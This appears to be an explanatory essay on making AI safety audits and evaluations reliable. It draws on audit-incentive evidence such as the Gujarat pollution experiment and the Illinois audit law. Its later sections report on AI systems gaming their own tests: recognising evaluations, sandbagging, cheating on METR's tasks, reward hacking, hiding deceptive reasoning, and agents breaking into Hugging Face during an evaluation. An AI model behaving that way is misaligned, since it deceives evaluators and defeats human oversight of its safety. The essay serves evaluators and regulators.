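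The next table covers all the pollutants. The last row is calculated from the others and assumes that auditors never reported a reading within the limit as over it. If they sometimes did, the true figures are higher.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to backchecks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
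| Share of readings over the limit that auditors reported as within it | At least 65% | At least 14% |

A favourable reading therefore had a likelihood ratio of at most about 1.5 under ordinary auditing and about 7 under reformed auditing. With the same ratios, a favourable safety audit in the running example would raise the probability of safety from 70% to 78% under ordinary auditing, which is too low for approval, and to 94% under reformed auditing. An evaluator who approved every system with a favourable report would have an expected loss of 1.76 in the first case and 0.38 in the second. Nobody knows whether AI auditors would behave like pollution auditors, but the comparison shows how much the value of the same type of report can vary.

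Auditors may not have caused the whole gap. They arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could have switched on its filters for the day, much as Volkswagen's cars turned on their emission controls for the official test. But factories could have done this under both systems, so it can't easily explain why the gap shrank so much under the reformed one.

### Did pollution fall?

About six months after the last audit visits, Duflo and colleagues measured pollution at factories in both groups. Those under the reformed system polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the difference came from cleaner waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories under the ordinary system account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

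The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the improvement and mostly remained over the limit. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened closure or cut off electricity in over 70% of the cases where it acted on readings more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those where readings were less than one and a half times the limit. Factories seem to have responded to accurate reports only when those reports were likely to bring severe penalties.

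Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits worth about $7,300, though they say these figures rest on strong assumptions.

### Which reforms deserve the credit

The experiment shows that the four reforms worked as a package, but not how much each one contributed, because every factory in the reformed group got all four. The only difference in timing was that the bonus started in the second year.

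The evidence on individual parts of the reform is weaker. In the reformed group, the pollution that auditors reported had been falling during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests that the bonus mattered, if nothing else changed for that group then. Late in the experiment, auditors also became more accurate at factories under the ordinary system after a backcheck there, probably because they realised that someone might check those factories too.

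Many audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and the same firm reported more honestly under the reformed one. The improvement therefore can't have come just from attracting better auditors. It also can't have come just from paying auditors more, since a firm could have spent the extra income on its work under either system.

The reforms probably depended on one another. Auditors who were paid more but not checked could have gone on inventing readings. If their work had been checked but they had not been randomly assigned, they would still have had a reason to build a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would have achieved little if the fee hadn't covered the cost of taking measurements. An AI regulator that adopted only the cheapest reform would have little reason to expect the same results.

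The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors might eventually collude with the people who check them. According to 3ie (2019), an organisation that funds evaluations of development programmes, the regulator approved the experiment's main changes (random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors) in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* confirms that the new guidelines require random assignment.

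### Shopping for a credit rating

Gujarat had dozens of small audit firms, so an auditor there may have had little reputation to protect. In credit rating, a few well-known agencies dominate the business of judging how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. The borrower usually chooses and pays the agency.

Duflo and colleagues cite two studies of how this affects ratings. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by borrowers probably had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied a single agency's ratings of bundles of loans. A team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades.

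Neither study directly observed a borrower shopping around, but both found that ratings moved with commercial interest. The second also shows that an organisation can have accurate information and still publish something more favourable. Having a small number of reputable AI auditors would therefore not be enough by itself. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors have better incentives in concentrated markets, but conclude from recent American history that even very concentrated markets don't keep reports reliable without oversight.

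Financial reforms have mostly not changed who chooses the auditor. In 2008, New York's attorney general got rating agencies to require payment upfront, which makes it harder for a borrower to pay only for a rating it likes. After the Enron accounting scandal, three former heads of the US securities regulator supported making companies change auditors regularly. Congress didn't adopt the idea, though it did create a body to oversee auditors of public companies.

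### Four levels of AI audit

The most detailed proposal for what auditors of AI should see comes from Brundage and colleagues, who set out four *AI Assurance Levels* (AALs) in January 2026. At higher levels, the auditor sees more, relies less on what the company says, and can be more confident in its conclusion.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | What it could still miss | Rough cost |
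|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Answers and written reasoning from several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off, plus a few internal documents | Any deliberate concealment, and gaps between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the model's internal workings, samples of training and test logs, full safety cases, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
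| AAL-3 | Several years | Every model in full, training data, internal messages about safety, and anything else the auditor asks for | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring tools | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, checks on the computer hardware and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

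An auditor at AAL-1 accepts most of the company's statements without checking them, so much of its report repeats the company's own claims. At AAL-2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's tests and checks that the model it examined is the one the company released. This addresses much of the selection problem and one simple form of manipulation, supplying a different version for testing. But the auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving it. AAL-3 is meant to catch most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a company that takes every opportunity to cheat, and might be needed to verify an agreement between rival countries.

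Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They describe AAL-3 as very difficult at present and AAL-4 as infeasible. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI systems and might gain from more auditing, though the paper openly describes the limits of what its lower levels can show.

The framework does not require payment to come from someone other than the audited company until AAL-3. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this is too late. Its audits took only about three days a year at each factory and some standard equipment, yet most violations went unreported when the factories chose and paid the auditors. Changing who pays for an AAL-1 audit would not require any of the technology that must be developed before AAL-3 is possible. Brundage and colleagues partly agree. They say it would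 be better to end direct financial dependence before the industry grows much further, and they call for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026.

### What developers mean by an outside assessment

Developers use outside assessors for several purposes, only some of which produce independent evidence. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, distinguishes three purposes.

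*Confirmation* means checking the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun tests, review whether they measure the right thing, or follow the whole argument from results to conclusion, as the reviewers of DeepMind's safety case did. Rerunning a test can expose coding errors and results that depend on the exact wording of a prompt. Reviewing the method can show that a test meant to measure bioweapon skills measures textbook biology instead, but it won't reveal mistakes in running the test.

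In *robustness* assessments, the assessor chooses the methods, including attempts to break the model's safeguards. These assessments are the most useful when a developer has picked an easy test or tuned its system to pass a familiar one.

*Supplementation* means lending the developer extra staff or expertise, such as a biologist who helps write its tests. The Forum says this is less about evaluating safety claims. Supplementation may leave the developer in full control of the results, so an evaluator who reads that "external experts were involved" should find out which of the three the developer means.

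In the Forum's account, developers engage assessors at the times and depths they expect to be most informative. This is reasonable for a company that wants to find its own mistakes, but for an evaluator it means the developer has also chosen when outsiders look and how closely.

Practice at the end of 2025 fell well short of even AAL-2. Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessors had the same access as ordinary users, and that a few had more under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. Developers sometimes didn't name their assessors, and they often updated their systems without giving assessors a chance to re-examine them. Assessors relied on the companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

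Even the three-month review of DeepMind's safety case relied mainly on published documents. Brundage and colleagues count METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models among the first AAL-1 audits.

Terms are slowly becoming more standard. OpenAI has published extracts from its pre-release testing agreements. AEF-1, a first set of standards for AI evaluations, requires assessors to disclose conflicts of interest, bars payment that depends on results, and lets assessors choose their own methods. Both would help an evaluator interpret a report, but the developer still decides whom to invite.

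### The Illinois audit law

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers. California and New York also have laws on frontier AI, but neither requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) sets an audit rule for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of the developer's safety documents. The auditor's report must describe its methods and any conflicts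 of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

The developer must publish the report within 30 days of receiving it, so it can't withhold an unfavourable one. But it can remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as long as it describes and justifies the cuts. The state receives the same redacted version. The developer must keep a full copy for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterwards, but DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see it. A regulator therefore has to trust the developer's judgement about which findings are too sensitive to share.

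The next table compares the law with what changed in Gujarat.

| | Gujarat, ordinary system | Gujarat, reformed system | Illinois from 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Factory | Researchers, at random | Developer |
| Who pays | Factory | Central fund | Developer |
| How the fee is set | By negotiation | Fixed in advance, high enough to cover the work | By negotiation, but not dependent on the result |
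| Who repeats the auditor's work | Nobody routinely | Engineering colleges, for 20% of readings | Nobody |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Bonus in the second year | None |

On these points, the Illinois law is much closer to the system that failed than to the one that worked. It is weaker than both in one respect, because factories in Gujarat had to change audit firms after three years and Illinois has no such requirement. But the law has some advantages over the ordinary system in Gujarat. It bans tying an auditor's pay to the audit's results, and it makes reports public, so outsiders can look for gaps. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report problems inside the company, which could make it riskier to mislead an auditor. And a few large developers will attract more scrutiny than hundreds of small factories.

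The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on safety policies and disclosure, including the duty to follow its own published policy, but doesn't have to judge whether a particular model is safe. A developer could faithfully follow a weak policy and get a clean report. An annual audit may also come months after a model's release.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, fines under the Illinois law can reach $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, and only the state's attorney general can enforce it. If approval is worth $500 million, a $3 million fine is 0.6% of that value and would barely reduce the share of results an evaluator has to audit to deter manipulation.

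Federal law might eventually take over part of this role. The Illinois law lets a developer comply by meeting a federal standard instead, if that standard includes audits at least roughly as strict as its own. DLA Piper cites a bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", as a sign that lawmakers elsewhere are considering independent audits.

Article 92 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose AI model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission can also request access to the model, including its source code. It can do this when the information a developer has supplied isn't enough to judge compliance, or to investigate risks on a very large scale. In these cases, the developer therefore can't choose a lenient assessor. But the Commission doesn't have to evaluate every model, and the article doesn't require anyone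 to repeat the experts' work.

### Adapting the Gujarat reforms to AI

In a closer copy of the Gujarat system, developers would pay into a common fund, and a public body would use it to hire auditors at a set fee and assign them to developers. But learning how a frontier developer works takes far longer than three one-day visits to a factory, so an auditor should stay for more than a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors, who need time to learn a client's books.

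There are also too few developers for a public body to recheck a random fifth of them each year. It could instead send a second team to every developer to repeat some of the first auditor's tests, and choose those tests only after the first auditor has reported. Like the engineering colleges in Gujarat, the second team should never compete for the main audits. Finding enough people would be difficult because many experts own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in the company but let other specialists who hold shares take part if they disclose them.

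A fixed fee has to be high enough to pay for the work the audit requires. If it covered only an AAL-1 audit, an auditor asked to reach AAL-2 would have the same reason to skip work as the underpaid auditors in Gujarat had.

### The case for limiting access

Developers have good reasons not to show auditors everything. Anyone who copies a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run it without the company's safeguards. Each additional person or computer with access to the weights makes a leak more likely. At least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. An auditor that works for several competitors could also carry ideas from one to another, even unintentionally. Privacy law and export controls restrict some kinds of sharing. The questions and answers in a bioweapons test can also be dangerous in themselves.

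The Frontier Model Forum adds that an outsider may be unable to exactly repeat a test that depends on secret techniques or on equipment the company can't safely share. Repeating everything would also take a lot of time and computing power, and even an exact repeat can give a different result because models' answers vary.

These arguments are strong against letting auditors take copies away, but weaker against letting them see the material. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, security testers and potential buyers. In a merger, for instance, a separate "clean team" may study confidential documents in an isolated environment without passing them to anyone who could exploit them. AI auditors could work at the developer's offices on monitored computers, with each person seeing only part of the material.

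One technical option is a *secure enclave*, a protected area of a computer chip that can let an auditor test a model without copying it and let the developer host the test without seeing the questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that weren't in commercial use. Hiding the questions matters as much as protecting the model, because a developer that sees them can train its next model on them.

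Security measures can still weaken an audit. Under the Illinois law, developers can require auditors to work on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Without notes, an auditor will find it harder to defend an unwelcome finding, as will a second team trying to check it. One solution would be to let the auditor keep full notes in a locked archive at the developer's offices, open to the regulator and any later auditor but not to the developer's staff.

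Developers also need a chance to correct mistakes in a report before it comes out, particularly if the auditor had only a few weeks. Brundage and colleagues propose that developers comment at fixed points and that the final record include their objections where appropriate, which lets them respond to the report without being able to block it.

When a developer refuses access altogether, the evaluator has to decide what the refusal means. Under their professional rules, financial auditors qualify their opinion or decline to give one if a company won't let them see what they need. Brundage and colleagues go further, saying that an AI auditor should draw an adverse inference if the company has no adequate justification for refusing.

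The strength of that inference depends on how many safe developers would also refuse. Suppose 30% of developers in the running example, safe and unsafe alike, have a genuine security reason to refuse, and half of the remaining unsafe developers refuse because they have something to hide. Then 30% of safe developers and 65% of unsafe ones refuse, and a refusing developer has a 52% chance of having a safe system. Suppose the evaluator then offers a secure room that resolves most of the genuine security concerns, leaving only 5% of developers with one. If everyone else behaves as before, 5% of safe developers and 52.5% of unsafe ones refuse, and the chance that a refusing developer has a safe system falls to 18%. Offering secure access therefore helps even when a developer declines it, because the refusal is much less likely to have an innocent explanation.

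## When the AI system itself shapes the results

An auditor with full access and no reason to please the developer can still get a misleading result, because an AI system can affect its own score. Some systems behave differently when a situation looks like a test, and some score well without doing the task. The developer may not know this and may pass on the result in good faith.

An AI system may behave better in a test than in use and so look safer than it is. It may also do badly on a test of a dangerous skill that it has, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

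### Which remedies still work

Fines have no obvious equivalent for an AI system, which has no money. The nearest penalties are retraining it or not releasing it, and whether either prospect affects its behaviour depends on its training. A regulator can still fine the developer, but an honest developer isn't manipulating the results itself, so the fine can only give it a reason to look harder for manipulation by the system.

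The system may also give up very little by manipulating a test, since it only has to behave well until the test ends. In the equilibrium with manipulation, the evaluator could approve 40% of passes because the system gave up 0.3 of the value of approval by manipulating. If the system gives up nothing, the share of passes the evaluator can approve falls to zero, even if the evaluator commits in advance.

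Without a penalty for manipulation, the evaluator would have to audit 79% of passes, up from 47%, to remove the incentive to manipulate. This works only if the system's behaviour responds to the odds of getting caught. If it doesn't, and every unsafe system manipulates, audits have to catch about 74% of manipulated passes before the remaining passes justify approval.

If every run is reported, readers can still tell when a developer has picked its best result, but a system that recognises the test may pass every run. Changing the auditor doesn't help if the new auditor's test is just as easy to recognise.

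Tamper resistance therefore matters more than it did with developers. The evaluator can control much of the information the system has about its situation, an advantage a factory inspector lacks. The evaluator can keep test questions out of the training data, start each run with no memory of the last one, and study the system's internal workings, though most of this needs the developer's cooperation. The evaluator can also check behaviour in real use, as the road tests did for Volkswagen's cars.

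### The evaluation game

Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) use game theory in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* to work out what a test can show about a system that adapts to it. They assume only that the system behaves as if it were reasoning strategically, not that it is conscious or has desires.

In their example, a company has built a coding assistant that might write insecure code. The company runs 1,000 tests, releases the assistant only if the tests reveal no fault, and expects people to use it 10,000 times. There is a 50% chance that the assistant is *misaligned*, which here means it gains from each piece of insecure code it writes after release. It gains nothing if the company doesn't release it.

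If a misaligned assistant can tell every test from real use, it can write secure code in the tests and insecure code afterwards. It then passes just as an aligned assistant would, so the company learns nothing about which kind it has, however many tests it runs. A pass would be excellent evidence of safety if, as in a naive argument, a misaligned assistant had a fixed fault rate. At a rate of 1%, for example, its chance of passing 1,000 tests would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

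Now suppose the tests look exactly like real use. A misaligned assistant can't behave one way in tests and another way after release, so it has a single fault rate *p* for both. Its expected gain is:

expected gain = (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000*p*

The assistant's gain depends on its chance of passing and the number of faults after release. With a higher fault rate, the assistant gains more if the company releases it, but release is less likely. The best rate for the assistant is 1 in 1,001.

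| Misaligned assistant | Chance of passing 1,000 tests | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Faults in 10,000 uses if released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a fixed 1% fault rate | 0.004% | about 23,000 | 100 |
| Can always recognise a test | 100% | 1 | 10,000 |
| Can never recognise a test | 37% | 2.7 | 10 |

In the last row, a pass raises the probability that the assistant is aligned only from 50% to 73%. But a misaligned assistant that passes does a thousandth of the damage it would do if it could recognise tests, so realistic tests limit harm even from the systems they fail to catch. If the company ran 10,000 tests, a misaligned assistant would still pass about 37% of the time but would produce only about one fault after release.

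Most real systems would probably get an occasional clue about whether they are being tested. If real use often contains a clue that no test contains, the assistant can behave well in every test and misbehave only when that clue appears. Adding more tests that lack the clue makes no difference. If instead some tests contain clues but real use never does, the assistant's best opportunity to misbehave is an input without a clue, and the company can catch it on the tests that look real. A few unrealistic tests may therefore do less harm than a feature of real use that the tests never reproduce.

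Kovařík and colleagues warn against concluding that a company could make harm negligible by running enough tests. Their calculation assumes that the company notices every fault, but a misaligned system could cause harm that looks like an honest mistake.

*Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to tests of dangerous skills. The system is given 50 tasks and loses its chance of release if its total score reaches a limit. At full effort it would average 78 points a task and usually reach a limit of 200 on the third task, so its best policy is to hold back early. With a limit of 1,000, it tries its hardest for the first five to ten tasks and then does worse. Dyer and colleagues propose a statistical test that uses only the scores to distinguish deliberate underperformance from a lack of skill. Their system has access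 to the limit and its running total, which an evaluator may be able to withhold.

### METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure how long a task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. Its measure, the *50% time horizon*, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, where length is the time the task takes a person. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had tested in the same way. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using strategies that the task forbids. The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

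| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% confidence interval | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model couldn't have done the task honestly |
| Drop the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done about as well on these tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Cheating shows the ability that the test measures |

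METR normally uses the first rule. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. The figure is too low if the model cheated on tasks it could have done honestly, but it could also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success.

Dropping the runs is neutral only if something like Rubin's "missing at random" condition holds. If the model cheated more often on tasks it couldn't otherwise do, the remaining runs make it look too capable. Dropping them also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR (2026) had expanded its set to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 took eight hours or more. The third estimate is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

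METR therefore called none of the three a robust measurement. An evaluator that required extra safeguards above 40 hours would have waived them under the first rule and imposed them under the other two. METR also said that the prompts and exact task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so a different set-up might have produced different figures.

How to score a run in which the model cheated depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that the model can't do a week of research unaided, a faked result shouldn't count as research, though the evaluator still doesn't know what the model could have done honestly. Every run with cheating is evidence against a claim that the model stays within its instructions.

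METR still concluded that the model's software and research skills were not significantly beyond the state of the art and that it would not enable fully automated AI research. Because the outside measurement had failed, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, so its conclusion rested partly on evidence the developer controlled. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post. METR says this review changed none of its conclusions, but that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information.

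METR found the model's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, since it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, because training could have taught it to avoid detection. A test before release can't settle whether the model behaves better or hides its misbehaviour better. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives guidance on judging whether training may suppress evidence of worse problems, and studying this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI has since agreed to give METR and three other evaluators some of that access, including to training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

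### How often models recognise tests

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Three sets of figures from November 2026 measure different parts of it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports an OpenAI study that compared a test of whether six models respect warnings with similar situations in real coding work. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment with a task that tempts models to take a forbidden shortcut.

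| Source | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Infobae | How often a model's written reasoning mentions a test | 57.0% to 83.7% in the test, 4.6% to 23.5% in real use |
| cheema | Audit transcripts in which internal signs of recognition are linked to a choice the model made | 43% for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 |
| peralice | Shortcut rate without and with a line saying that the task is part of a benchmark | 34% and 7% for Fable 5.2, 57% and 53% for Fable 5.1 |

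To decide how far to discount a pass, the evaluator needs to know how recognising the test changes the system's behaviour, as well as how often it happens. Suppose an unsafe system in the running example passes as often as a safe one whenever it recognises the test. If it recognises the test 43% of the time, 52% of unsafe systems pass, and a system that passes is only 81% likely to be safe. Recognition does no harm if it doesn't change behaviour. If it makes safe systems fail, the evaluator's main problem is rejecting safe systems.

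In OpenAI's study, all six models unexpectedly respected warnings less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones. The models' guesses about the test's purpose seem to have mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They respected the warning in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they inferred that it was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warning for one of those instructions.

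Peralice's result for Fable 5.2 is in the opposite direction. An evaluator that measured the shortcut rate only with the extra line would have underestimated it by a factor of almost five. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one task. An Anthropic system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* provides some support from an earlier model. Misaligned behaviour increased moderately when Anthropic suppressed one of that model's internal signals of test recognition.

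Cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report this kind of effect for Mythos 5.2. The 43% figure measures how often recognition seemed to shape a choice, but not whether the choice was better or worse, or by how much. The evaluator therefore can't tell how much of Mythos 5.2's improvement over Mythos 5.1 in the sandbox tests would carry over to real use.

Percentages from different studies are also hard to compare. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) finds that the choice of model to generate the examples of ordinary use accounts for 11.25% of the variance in measured recognition and can change which model ranks highest. A question that reveals recognition well in one model may do hardly better than chance in another.

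A model's written output may not match what happens inside it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models it examined had internal states that distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones. A model may respond to signs of a test without ever mentioning the test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 openly available models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

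Models from developers other than OpenAI and Anthropic also recognize safety tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the firm Neo Research found this behavior in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It also seems to be increasing. In March 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that reasoning about grading and oversight became more common during training to improve capabilities.

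OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that a test can overstate or understate misbehaviour when a model recognises it, but points out that models that did better in the warnings test also tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore rank models correctly and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour for each. The ranking is little help to an evaluator with a fixed approval threshold. OpenAI still uses such tests, along with monitoring of real work and AI agents that search for failures.

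Anthropic says its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe, which would weaken the evidence from behaviour. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, the company is making its tests more realistic but intends to keep other lines of argument. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* suggests realism can help, since models identified its simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as they did real ones. But OpenAI warns that small inconsistencies can reveal a simulation, and that a test which seems realistic to one generation of models may not seem so to the next.

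### What a finite evaluation leaves out

A system can also produce misleading results without recognising that it is being tested, because developers train systems to score well. Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that any system trained this way will neglect whatever the evaluation leaves out.

In their model, the quality of a system's work has several dimensions, such as accuracy and brevity, and the evaluation measures only some of them. The system has limited effort to divide among them. Its behaviour depends partly on the score and partly on what the developer really wants:

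weight on a measured quality = *λr* + (1 − *λ*)*w*

weight on an unmeasured quality = (1 − *λ*)*w*

Here *w* is the true value of the quality, *r* is its weight in the score, and *λ* (lambda) is how far the score drives behaviour. Suppose two qualities each have a *w* of 1, but the evaluation measures only one of them, with an *r* of 1. If *λ* is 0.5, the resulting weights are 1 for the measured quality and 0.5 for the other. If quality rises with the square root of effort, the system puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality and 20% into the other, when an even split would be best.

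Wang and Huang prove that, under their assumptions, a system never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured quality, and that its work is worse overall than it could be. They also prove that evaluation falls behind as systems get more tools, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. Because tools can interact, an evaluator may need to check each pair of tools as well as each tool, which makes 55 checks for 10 tools and 5,050 for 100. An evaluator that can run five checks per tool covers 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100.

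The paper also claims that the distortion keeps growing as coverage falls, but the proof doesn't establish this. If the evaluation in the example measured neither quality, both weights would be 0.5 and the system would divide its effort equally, with no distortion.

Wang and Huang also present two ideas as conjectures, which they analyze only partially. The first is that, above some level of capability, a system will start to put effort into making its work harder to evaluate. The second is that more capable systems could then serve their developers worse than less capable ones. The part they proved already gives an evaluator good reason to ask which qualities the developer trained the system to score well on, and to test some others.

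### If no strategy is involved

A system can behave differently during a test without planning to, though terms like "holding back" or "gaming" the test can suggest a plan. Kovařík and colleagues give an example from a computer simulation of evolution. Researchers removed digital organisms that reproduced too quickly during test periods. Without any organism planning it, the population evolved to reproduce slowly in those periods and quickly the rest of the time.

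Language models may be doing something equally simple. A comment on *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* suggests that models often complete the task out of habit, then interpret the situation so that this seems to be what the developers wanted. OpenAI's finding fits this better than a plan to look safe, since models with such a plan would be unlikely to do worse in the test. Fable 5.1's shortcut rate also barely changed when the prompt mentioned a benchmark. Fable 5.2's large drop is stronger evidence of a plan to look safe, although a learned association between benchmarks and good behaviour could also explain it.

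If the sceptics are right, the evaluator should still discount a pass by the same amount, since unsafe systems pass just as often. But improvements to the test would work better, because a habit doesn't adjust to a new detector as a developer or a strategic system might. Suppose 10% of unsafe systems in the running example have a habit that raises their chance of passing to 95%, and the rest pass 20% of the time. A detector that catches 40% of the passes due to this habit reduces the expected loss from 0.70 to 0.675. The same detector gave the evaluator no benefit when developers could respond by manipulating more.

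The evaluator can also change the test without determining what the system is like inside. Graber (2026), in *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, models the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation, and finds that the agents' behaviour depended on their beliefs about how the scorer checked results.

Training can adapt a system to a test even if the system isn't acting strategically. Kovařík and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI penalised its o3 model for deceptive reasoning, and the model eventually stopped showing the reasoning but kept the behaviour. If a developer trains a system against a detector, or keeps whichever version triggers it least often, the detector may be unable to catch the resulting system. The evaluator should therefore withhold some tests and detectors from the developer until the system is finished.
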